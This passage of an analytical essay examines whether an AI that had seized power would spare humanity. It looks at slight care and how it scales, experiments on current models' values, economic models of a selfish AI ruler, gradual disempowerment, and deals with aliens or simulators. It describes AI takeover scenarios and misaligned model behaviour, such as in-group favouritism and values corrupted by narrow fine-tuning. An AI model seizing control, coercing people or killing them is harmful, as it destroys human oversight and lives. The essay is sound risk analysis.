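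This settles what he means, but not how likely an AI is to care in that way. Christiano's argument doesn't settle that either, because it shows only that societies spend more than a trillionth of their present wealth on odd causes. They might not spend the same share if they became a trillion times richer.

One critic said that caring in shares suits humans, and minds that work like parliaments of subagents, but not AIs trained by trial and error. In such a parliament, each subagent would control some of the mind's resources, and one that cared about people could use its share to help them. Another critic thought that an AI so insensitive to large numbers would be bad at many other things. This objection is less convincing, because an AI following the second formula can count galaxies as well as any other AI; it only values the billionth one less than the first.

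Greenblatt's galaxy example suggests a third possibility, that an AI might have a firm rule against killing and so wouldn't need to compare people with galaxies. Most people who refuse to commit murder for $10,000 would also refuse for $10 million, because they don't put a price on murder. However, an AI that had just seized the world would already have broken many of the rules its developers tried to give it.

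Slight care could also fail to protect people for more mundane reasons. An AI might care equally about ten billion causes, in which case each would get less than a billionth of its resources. It might also be somewhat erratic. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes pointed out that an AI that sometimes picks the kind option in a single choice may rarely complete a kind plan with many steps, because it can change its mind at each step. Keeping billions of people alive would take many steps.

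Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would care enough in its own right at about 35%. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from this dispute. Whether an AI is kind is a separate question from how its kindness scales with wealth, which has received far less attention.

### Preferences that point the other way

Christiano's argument applies to unkind preferences too. He writes that with so little at stake for the AI, even tiny preferences either way would matter more than the resources it could gain by killing people. An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might "just not like humans very much". If each of its 200 preferences had a 1% chance of being incompatible with human survival, there would again be an 87% chance that it had at least one such preference.

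Weak, odd preferences are normally harmless because stronger concerns keep people from acting on them. Someone who would slightly prefer a neighbour's house to be blue doesn't repaint it, because that would start a quarrel and might get them arrested. An AI with total power would face no such obstacle. If a blue Earth made up two billionths of what it valued, and human survival one billionth, it would paint the Earth blue even if the paint killed everyone.

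Many such conflicts are easy to resolve, though. If this AI could move people into shelters using a tenth of a billionth of its resources, it would get both things it wanted. Greenblatt makes this point in reply to a commenter who had listed other things an AI might optimise the Earth for, such as beauty, economic growth or obedience to the law.

Shelters wouldn't protect people from an AI whose preferences are about people themselves. An AI might want everyone to be calmer, more honest or more grateful to it, and change their brains until they were. Their bodies would survive, but Greenblatt counts a sufficiently drastic change without consent as death.

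One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering or in power over others, and thought a quick death might be better than the result of such a mixture. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He disputed only the claim that it would be indifferent. Unlike most hostile motives, cruelty and love of power require living victims, so they would give an AI a reason to keep some people alive.

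Kind preferences seem more likely than unkind ones, because human writing condemns murder far more often than it recommends it and developers train their models to be considerate. Greenblatt also thinks that an AI that reflected on a strange wish about the people now alive would probably replace it with something less specific. But the same could happen to a wish to keep those people alive, so reflection favours kindness only if the kindness is already general, such as respect for any existing being.

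### What current models value

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how AI models weigh the interests of others. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes, then used those choices to infer how much of one good each model would trade for another. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. It might deny these preferences if asked directly. The method gives each outcome a score and assumes that the model usually picks the outcome with the higher score. According to the summary in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), these scores describe larger models' choices better, which suggests that values become more coherent as models grow.

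A more direct test of slight care is whether a model will give something up. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a farming game in which nine models drove tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 208. The models had more fuel than they needed. They all avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

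When the instructions said the crew would be scored partly on morality but didn't mention animals, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over animals in 0.4% of its encounters with them, and GPT-4o mini did so in 98.8%. When the instructions left morality out, the results were much worse.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
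| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

These models could identify killing an animal as wrong, but most wouldn't give up 1% of a tank of spare fuel to avoid it unless something had reminded them of morality. Some drove over animals even when the detour used no extra fuel. This is the kind of neglect Greenblatt worries about. However, the animals were simulated, and some models' reasoning described the situation as a game.

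The amount of fuel a detour took also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when a detour took 1 unit and 38.7% when it took 8. This doesn't settle whether the model would use a fixed share of its fuel or a fixed amount to spare animals, because Brazilek and colleagues varied how much fuel a detour took but not how much the model had. An experiment that kept the detour at 2 units and made the tank a thousand times larger would come closer to answering that question.

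Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how five models treat other AIs. They tested, for example, whether a model would comfort another that was struggling, give up its own computing time, or add protections to an experiment that might harm its subject. Claude Opus 4.8 did such things 38% of the time and the other models 27–32%, mostly without being told to. The researchers can't say whether concern for the other AI caused this behaviour.

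Two of their results are less encouraging about how a much more capable mind would treat people. Claude showed more concern for larger models than for smaller ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across 66 models. When a user asked it to make a false promise to a very small model, it reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". A superintelligence might think about people the same way. Claude also favoured its own kind. It shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, and 15% with a Claude model labelled as GPT.

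Models' regard for animals seems to follow human custom. The models tested in *Speciesism in AI* (2025) judged the use of animals for fur to be wrong 49% of the time, but their use for meat only 28% of the time. *Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude and found that the values Claude expressed depended heavily on the task and on the user's values. An AI that had taken over might have no user whose values it could follow.

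Training can also undo good values quickly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers further trained four models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or risky financial tips. All four, including the one that earlier training had made best behaved, became misaligned on unrelated subjects. One model recommended absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity.

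### From current models to an AI in power

None of these models has taken over the world, and an AI that had would not be typical of its kind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 powerful AIs, 600 care strongly about people, 200 care slightly and 200 don't care at all. If 1% of the first group and 40% of each of the others would seize power if they could, that gives 6 takeovers by AIs that care strongly, 80 by AIs that care slightly and 80 by AIs that don't care. So although 80% of the whole group care about people at least slightly, only about 52% of those that take over do.

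The figures are invented, but they illustrate why kind behaviour in ordinary models is a poor guide to what an AI would do after a takeover. They also show that a takeover would mostly rule out strong care for people, not slight care, because an AI that gives people a billionth of the weight in its values has almost as much reason to seize power as one that gives them none.

A superintelligence would also have options that no current model has. A model in a farming game can spare a pig or run it over, but it can't replace the pig with something it likes better. It also hasn't spent years revising its own values, as a superintelligence might have. Current models often behave well when they suspect a test, although in *HarvestBench* telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that it was being tested made no clear difference.

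The evidence still bears on the dispute, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what values an AI would get from training on human text and human approval. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a post from November 2025, observes that models have stayed "really nice and somewhat naive" as companies trained them harder. If kindness were as hard to produce as Yudkowsky thinks, its regular appearance in models would be a little surprising. He could answer that a model can learn to act kindly without valuing kindness, and the experiments so far can't rule that out. But they do count against the idea that an AI's values would be drawn at random from all possible values, because the concerns that appear in models are recognisably human, even if models apply them unevenly and easily forget them.

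## Whether people would be worth keeping for their work or trade

An AI that didn't care about people might still need them. Human workers run its power stations, repair the machines that make its chips and mine the quartz those chips require, and an AI that killed these workers too early would soon stop running. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely, using its own factories, mines and robots, if every human suddenly died. She says AIs would have to reach this point before they killed the last person, or they would die out too. Researchers at the think tank RAND list a similar condition for human extinction.

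An AI could kill everyone before it finished building its robots, since solar panels last for decades and chips for several years, but it would need to be sure of finishing in time, and that would be hard. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to write down. Cotra expects AIs to pick this up through training or by trial and error. But an AI with even a 1% chance of being wrong about that would be risking 1% of everything it wanted, which is far more than a patient AI would lose by keeping the engineers alive.

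An AI that depended on human workers wouldn't need everybody. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. An AI in full control could keep those workers and the people who feed them, and let billions of others die, so its dependence on people protects much better against extinction than against mass death. The number of people it needed would also shrink as automation spread. Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them, a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do. Cotra points out that once AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people, they could rely on a few who had been coerced or had joined them willingly.

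### How soon machines could manage alone

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree mostly about robots. Lee thinks that today's humanoid robots can't match the human hand, and that repairs and energy use are an even bigger problem. He has also seen that even simpler machines can spread slowly. The sidewalk robots he reported on six years ago delivered lunches well, but they still aren't everywhere. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. She adds that a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and design microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

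Production of humanoid robots is certainly growing fast. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports a count of nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Nobody knows the exact number. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) includes a count of only 19,100, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, give a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. It is also unclear how useful the robots are. According to Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, the next test is whether they can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

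If factories made 50,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 30 million in a little over nine years. That is close to Cotra's guess, both in the size of the workforce and in the ten years needed to build it. If each robot broke beyond repair after a week, factories would have to make 30 million a week to keep that many working, and at the same rate of growth they would take about 15 years to reach that output. Poor reliability would therefore delay self-sufficiency by several years but not prevent it, as long as production kept doubling. Lee's much longer forecast depends on further obstacles, such as the limitations of robots' hands and knowledge that nobody has written down.

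### Comparative advantage

People could still be useful to an AI that no longer needed them. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says an industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches "supremacy" when people only get in the way and are no longer worth the cost of their food. Between those two points, an AI could survive without people but would be worse off.

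Some economists expect this middle period to last because of a principle called comparative advantage. Suppose an AI's robot can make 100 parts or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can make one part or clean one room. The robot is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to clean a room it could have made 10 parts, while the person could have made only one. If the AI gives the person 5 parts for each room cleaned, the AI gains 5 parts and the person gains 4. Both can gain from trade however good the robot is, as long as the person's disadvantage is smaller at one job than at the other.

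The example assumes that the person will be there anyway. In eight hours, the person cleans eight rooms and saves the AI 48 minutes of robot time. If the land that grows the person's food could power a robot for more than 48 minutes a day, and the AI had a spare robot, the AI would gain more by taking the land, even if the person worked for free. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would supply around 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about forty humanoid robots day and night at 500 watts each.

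Yudkowsky makes this objection in the essay on sunlight published by MIRI. He says the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, and that this is why comparative advantage couldn't save horses when cars replaced them. He thinks it would be strange if people could make more of what a superintelligence values from a given amount of sunlight than the superintelligence could.

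The objection is correct, but only when land is scarce. An AI with enough empty desert for its solar panels loses nothing by leaving farms to feed people, so it could benefit from keeping them even for simple work such as cleaning.

Even people who are optimistic about jobs tend to accept that comparative advantage guarantees people work without guaranteeing that they can eat. *AGI will not make labor worthless* agrees, though it argues that people and AIs are different enough to specialise and trade with each other. It also argues that humans will own the AIs and spend the profits on things other humans make, but after an AI takeover those owners would have nothing to spend.

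### Trading with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is because we can't tell ants what we want, a difficulty an AI wouldn't have with us. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which she prices at $3. If we could instruct them, she guesses they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, less than a human cleaner would cost at $35 an hour. They could also clear pipes, look for leaks inside walls, or leave a house when asked so that nobody had to poison them.

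Grace is right that a weak creature can still be useful, but being able to communicate doesn't always lead to trade. People can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to benefit from their work, yet they mostly own them instead of bargaining with them. An AI might prefer to own us in the same way, which would at least keep some people alive.

A more serious problem is that ants can do things people can't, while Grace accepts that people may at some point have no such advantage over AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, a person working with an AI beats a person alone but loses to an AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that were far more varied than humans and much cheaper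 to run. Yudkowsky extends his Arnault comparison to trade by pointing out that Arnault won't pay $77 for an Oreo cookie he can get for less elsewhere, even if he would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it.

This seems right about a superintelligence that has had time to build whatever it likes. It applies less well to the first years after a takeover, when the AI might have designed better partners than people but not yet built them. Grace notes that AI could become very powerful well before it can do everything people do, and people might then have niche uses for a while.

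### Four models of a selfish AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson works out in more detail how self-interest might restrain an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. He imagines an AI that needs zinc for its paperclips and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it. He then makes the people's position weaker and weaker. The letters in the table stand for what the AI gains from each choice.

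| Situation | AI's outcomes, from best to worst | The AI holds back if |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish it | Steal unpunished (S), trade (E), be punished (−P) | Punishment costs people less than the theft |
| People can flee to rival AIs | Steal everything (S), skim (T), take what remains after people flee (s), trade (E) | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T |
| One AI rules everyone | Steal everything (S), tax (T), take what ruined people make (s), trade (E) | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T |
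| The AI has only one chance to deal | Steal a surplus (S), trade (E), ignore people (I), steal their bare necessities (s) | β ≥ I/E for trade; otherwise it ignores people |

While governments are still strong enough to punish the AI, it steals only if it doesn't expect them to. Their threat isn't credible if punishing a theft would leave people worse off than tolerating it. Otherwise the AI expects to be punished, so it trades.

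An AI too strong to punish might still have rivals. If it steals everything, people move what production they can to the territory of another AI that takes less. Thompson calls the alternative "skimming", which means taking an amount small enough that people stay. The AI prefers to skim if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

where δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. The left side is the value of skimming every year forever, and the right side is the value of stealing everything now and getting by on what remains. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims as long as δ is at least two-thirds.

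With a single AI in charge, people have nowhere else to go, but the same inequality applies. If the AI takes everything, its future takings fall because people have no reason to produce more than they need. A patient AI therefore taxes them instead, as a sensible dictator would. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He thinks an AI that enslaved people would make similar calculations, and might give them food, healthcare and education if that made them more productive.

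In the bleakest model, the AI gets one chance to take what it can and has no stake in what happens later. People respond by making only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make afterwards. It pays if β, the value it places on getting something slightly later relative to getting it now, is at least I/E, where I is the value to the AI of ignoring people and E is the value of trading with them. If I is 30 and E is 60, β must be at least a half. The people then deliver the zinc they promised, because the AI would otherwise seize the little they have. If β is too low, the AI ignores the people, who remain poor but survive.

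Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is short-sighted. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, as some safety researchers have proposed, could backfire. Greenblatt argues that impatient AIs have less reason to attempt a takeover, which is a reason in favor of such training. Both could be right, since Greenblatt's point is about whether an AI seizes power and Thompson's is about how it behaves afterwards.

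### Whether human output is worth having

The models show that an AI would have a reason to keep people if it wanted what they make, but not that it would want those things. Thompson addresses this gap in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. He says a superintelligence could make its own zinc but would rather spend its time on harder problems such as interstellar engineering.

Thompson's own formula can be used to test this. Suppose the AI, after stealing everything, could put robots on the people's land and get R units of zinc a year from them. R then replaces s in the inequality. Let S be 100 and T be 40, as before, and let R be 50. An AI with δ at 0.9 would get 400 from taxing people forever and 550 from replacing them. With δ at 0.99, it would get 4,000 from taxing them and 5,050 from replacing them. Whenever the robots produce more than the tax brings in, the AI gets more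 by replacing people, however patient it is, and a more patient AI loses more by keeping them. Thompson's optimism about patience therefore depends on people being hard to replace.

Payment in advance has a similar weakness, because people who refuse to make zinc still occupy land and use water. In the model, the AI ignores people who have almost nothing because robbing them isn't worth the trouble, but an AI that wanted the land they occupied wouldn't ignore them.

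Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a by-product, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that they would try harder to find the money if the harm were worse. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what human labour would be worth once computers can do every economically valuable job. A worker would still earn what it would cost to do the same work with computers, because hiring the worker frees those computers for something else. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be higher than before such AI existed. If they weren't, people could set up a zone without AI and work as they had before.

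That proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Restrepo says it fails if people in the zone have to compete with AI for land or energy, though he thinks AI would also help expand the supply of both. Even then, he argues, people as a group wouldn't lose, because they own the land. Replying in *Discussion*, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" and point out that materials, space and energy could all be limiting. After a takeover, the ownership argument fails, since nobody would be left to enforce people's title to their land.

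Restrepo's figures also imply that human labour would eventually matter very little. He puts the world's present computing power at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains still have far more computing power than all computers. But he cites an estimate that computing power could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run, and all human brains together would then add less than one part in 10²⁶. A patient AI might lose around a billionth of its resources by sparing people, so their labour would make up for that loss only if it greatly sped up the AI's early growth. An AI that was already growing without people would need another reason to keep them.

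### Losing everything without a takeover

People could also become useless to the economy without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a good deal of voluntary obedience. Even cruel regimes needed people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

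AI could remove this protection step by step, even if nobody wants to harm people. Companies replace their staff with AI because their competitors are doing so. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and businesses find it more profitable to sell to other AI-run businesses than to households. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep voters happy, and companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby against attempts to slow the change.

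Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people might be richer than they are today, through investments or government payments, but have very little influence over the economy's direction. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because businesses stop maintaining supply chains that only people depend on. If wages stayed the same while competition for land and energy doubled food prices every year, a household that now spends 15% of its income on food would need 120% after three years.

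*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate that wages have a 33% chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. Wages that low would not necessarily cause mass starvation, because people can also live on savings, pensions, welfare payments or their own crops.

### Whether the decline would stop

In the past, mass deaths made the survivors' labour more valuable. Wages rose in England after the Black Death because landowners had to compete for the remaining workers. This wouldn't happen in Restrepo's long-run economy, where the cost of doing the work with computers caps a worker's wage however few workers remain. If half of humanity died, the other half wouldn't earn any more. Food might not get cheaper either if AI companies were setting the price of land. There is therefore no obvious point at which market forces would start to help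 the survivors.

People might stop the process themselves. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, and that a threat on this scale would provoke political movements and perhaps serious conflict. Billions of people seem very unlikely to go hungry quietly while they can still vote, strike or riot. But these pressures work best early on, because a strike doesn't threaten a company without workers, and a riot is much less of a threat to a government with a robot police force.

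Keeping people alive would also become easier to afford. Giving eight billion people $3 a day would take about $9 trillion a year, roughly 8% of the world's present output. If output grew a thousandfold and food prices didn't rise, it would take less than 0.01%. A government, a few rich AI owners or the AIs themselves could pay for it if they cared even slightly about people. Even owners who cared only about themselves would presumably keep themselves and their families alive. For them to die too, the owners would have to lose control of their AIs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen, partly because AI-run businesses may become too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee.

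Kulveit and colleagues say the process could plausibly lead to human extinction, but market forces alone probably couldn't kill everyone. A family that owns a farm and grows its own food doesn't need wages and can refuse to sell, whatever the land is worth to others. To kill such people, the AI economy would have to force them off their land, perhaps with taxes they couldn't pay, or heat or poison the land until nothing grew.

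## Whether outside parties could give an AI reason to spare people

People who had nothing an AI wanted might still survive if somebody else paid for them. Sparing everyone would take so little from a patient AI without serious rivals that a civilisation with many galaxies could easily afford the price. The AI would accept if

q × R > C

where C is what it loses by sparing people, R is the payment, and q is how much likelier the payment becomes if people live. If the AI would receive the same payment after killing everyone, q is zero and the payment gives it no reason to spare anyone.

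Greenblatt's relative optimism depends largely on such deals. In his notes for Redwood Research, he guesses there is an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether its own or from others. He has also put the chance that the AI's own values would be enough at about 35%. If both figures are right, outsiders would supply the motive in about three-quarters of the cases where the AI's own values don't. A reader who commented on the notes was much more doubtful, giving 1% to deals with humans who had solved alignment in other versions of history and 5–10% to deals with aliens.

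### Selling people to aliens

The simplest reason would be ordinary trade. The AI could expand into space, meet aliens who want humans, and sell them some. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Another commenter asked why aliens would want people in a zoo if the AI didn't, and suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens, so a few might care even if the average alien doesn't.

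The AI would have to believe that such aliens exist within reach and would give it more in exchange for people than it loses by keeping them alive. It might also have to wait a very long time for the exchange. David Matolcsi reasons in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would already have taken the Earth. Even if the AI and the aliens set out now at nearly the speed of light, they would meet only after about 50 million years.

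Storing brain scans and DNA for that long would be much easier than looking after a living population. The prospect of a sale therefore gives an AI a good reason to record people before killing them, but a weaker reason to let them live. The aliens could strengthen the reason to let people live by paying only for a population that the AI had never wiped out, if they could check.

Chakrabarti (2025), an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, suggests that aliens may have picked up Earth's radio signals or may already be watching, and that they might trust an AI more if it had treated people well. But if the AI spared people only to impress the aliens, the aliens could learn little from its kindness about how it would treat them once it could safely betray them.

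The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that kind aliens might not offer an AI resources to spare humans in particular, because they could use the same resources to create a trillion happy beings of their own. They would make that offer only if they regarded humanity's death as a loss that those beings couldn't make up for.

### An AI that suspects a test

An AI might also spare people because it can't tell whether its world is real. According to Matolcsi, Rolf Nelson proposed this on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mentions it under the name "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's version is much more detailed.

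He imagines that humanity solves alignment, settles a large part of the universe, and then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To pass their test, it has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people alone, and rewrite its code so that it will never harm them. If it passes, the simulators give it ten real planets; otherwise, it can expect at most a server to run on.

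The AI has to bind itself to spare people while it is still too limited to tell a good simulation from reality. Later, as it spreads through space, it will probably conclude that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much. But because it has already bound itself, it can no longer decide to kill people.

Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a test. Sparing people gains it R if it is being tested and loses it C if it isn't, so it should spare them if

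p × R > (1 − p) × C

With a reward of ten planets and a loss of one, p has to be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. But the AI would probably lose mainly time, and a month's delay would put one 60-billionth of the reachable universe, about 17 billion stars, out of its reach. Ten planets would be far too small a reward to make up for that. Matolcsi recognises the problem and thinks enough people would care about their families' survival to offer a ten-millionth of everything humanity owned.

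| What the AI loses by sparing people | Reward for passing | Chance of a test needed |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 10 planets | 1 in 11 |
| A month's delay | 1 ten-millionth of the universe | 1 in 6,000 |
| A year's delay | 1 ten-millionth of the universe | 1 in 500 |
| A year's delay, with aliens competing for space | 1 ten-millionth of the universe | 1 in 11 |

The last row uses Matolcsi's upper estimate of one part in 100 million for a year's delay when aliens are expanding towards the Earth.

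These thresholds are low, but they assume that simulators reward only kindness, and Soares sees no particular reason why they would. A commenter pointed out that an AI that had killed everyone could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for being ruthless. If the AI being tested thought both kinds of simulation equally likely and their rewards equally large, the incentives would cancel out. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants would be the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in history. He also expects them to offer larger rewards than an AI would, because many people would gladly give up ten distant planets to save the Earth, while an AI that only wants paperclips would lose by giving up ten planets to gain one.

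The AI might also ignore the idea, which Matolcsi considers a serious possibility because many shrewd people would never give up something real for a reward from hypothetical simulators. He also doesn't think the scheme would prevent violence during the takeover. He would reduce the reward with each death, but an AI racing a rival would care much more about winning than about losing part of a reward.

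### Payments from worlds that solved alignment

Soares objects that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in reality as a whole. Running a trillion simulated copies of the AI doesn't give the simulators any more planets to offer it. Such an AI would care about how much the simulators offer and in how many worlds they exist.

Without the simulations, Matolcsi's proposal becomes acausal trade. One version relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. In some branches people solve alignment, and in others a paperclip maximiser takes over. The people who solve alignment can't reach the other branches, but they could work out which AIs would spare people in exchange for paperclips, then make the paperclips in their own branch.

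The AI would have to believe that these humans exist, that they can predict its choice, and that they reward only AIs that spare people. It would also have to value paperclips it will never see. An AI might not reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents that do so don't necessarily gain more resources, so competition might not favour them. Matolcsi would run the simulations anyway, partly because some AIs might take the possibility that they are being tested more seriously than a deal with another branch.

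If people win in a fraction w of branches, and an AI loses C by sparing people in a branch where it wins, the winners have to give up at least C × (1 − w)/w in each of their branches to save everyone else. The table sets C at a month's delay and assumes that every branch has the same resources.

| Branches where people win | What the winners must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 7 billion of what they own |
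| 1 in a million | 1 part in 60,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 17% |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | 600 billion times what they own |

The last row reflects Soares's objection that too few branches may survive to offer an AI enough in trade. He distinguishes a person's uncertainty from the share of branches that survive. An engineer may give a bridge a 50% chance of holding, but if its design is bad, it will collapse in practically every branch. Similarly, a 20% chance that people solve alignment doesn't mean that they solve it in 20% of branches. If survival required 75 lucky coin flips, people in the surviving branches would struggle to secure even one star for those in the other branches, even if they offered everything they had.

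Matolcsi answers that the branches could have split 200 years ago rather than today, as long as some of their people would want to help. He and Greenblatt also argue that the world is too chaotic for 75 coin flips to be a reasonable figure, since small quantum events affect who is born and who falls ill. If the outcome were nearly fixed, they say, Soares's own work on AI safety could hardly affect it.

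Soares clarified that 75 was the point at which the winners could no longer offer a star, not an estimate of how close people are to winning. He agreed that 75 flips made fifty years ago would very likely be enough. But he thinks that although branches that split off long ago contain more survivors, those survivors would care less about us and have many more doomed populations to save. People in a branch that split off last year would care about us as near-copies of themselves, but almost all of them would be dead too.

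His second objection is that the winners may prefer to spend their resources on something else. He guesses that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. Another commenter said that the winners could build more Earths themselves, using far fewer resources than they would have to give an AI to spare one elsewhere. This is a good reason to refuse the deal for someone who wants as many happy people as possible, but not for someone who wants particular people not to die.

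Matolcsi thinks that many people are in the second group and that only a few of them would have to contribute. If the winners shared the universe equally among eight billion people, 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it. On the table's figures, if people won in one branch in ten, slightly more than one person's share would cover a month's delay in all the others. He also finds it odd to warn parents that AI will kill their children and then refuse to use a billionth of the future to save them.

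It is less certain that the payers would keep their word after the danger had passed. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult might keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. After the discussion he weakened his promise, saying he would support the scheme when the time came if nobody had found a serious new objection.

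### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could insure one another instead of relying on charity. For example, three planets might each have an independent 50% chance of losing to an AI. If every planet that wins pays to save those that lose, everyone dies only when all three lose, so each planet's chance of extinction falls from 50% to 12.5%.

Soares compared this to a smoker with a huge tumour trying to join a cancer insurance pool. More competent civilisations would know they were safer and would refuse to join on equal terms. Greenblatt replied that each civilisation would have wanted the agreement before it knew how competent it was, and that some decision theories recommend keeping such agreements afterwards. Soares also expects failures to be correlated. If alignment is too hard for one planet like ours, it may be too hard for nearly all of them,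 and the pool would have very few resources when they were needed.

Soares had also argued that the winners couldn't tell which misaligned AIs existed, so they would waste most of the resources they offered on imaginary ones. After discussing the dispute privately with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that this argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". The winners could, for example, wait until an alien civilisation in their own territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, and make the offer to that AI.

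Soares still thinks that the scheme amounts to a sale to local aliens, who could buy the survivors without posing as simulators, and that whatever the buyers did with people would probably be strange rather than nice. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, treats survival scenarios as niche and says it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Soares's concession removes one reason for that confidence, but his argument about correlated failures is still a good one.

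### Cooperation without a deal

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) starts from the idea that an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. Suppose two copies of a program, in separate rooms, can each keep $1 or send the other copy $3. Neither can influence the other, but they will almost certainly choose alike. A copy that sends the money can therefore expect to receive $3, while a copy that keeps its dollar can expect only $1. ECL doesn't require anyone to reward the AI for a particular act or to be able to predict what the AI will do.

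If the universe is large enough, it may contain very many agents who reason alike but want different things. An AI that spared people might then take its choice as evidence that evolved civilisations elsewhere were doing small favours for AIs like itself. Suppose these civilisations together had as many resources as the AIs and might spend a millionth of their own on such favours. Sparing people would then be worth a month's delay if it raised the AI's estimate of the chance of those favours by more than 1 in 60,000.

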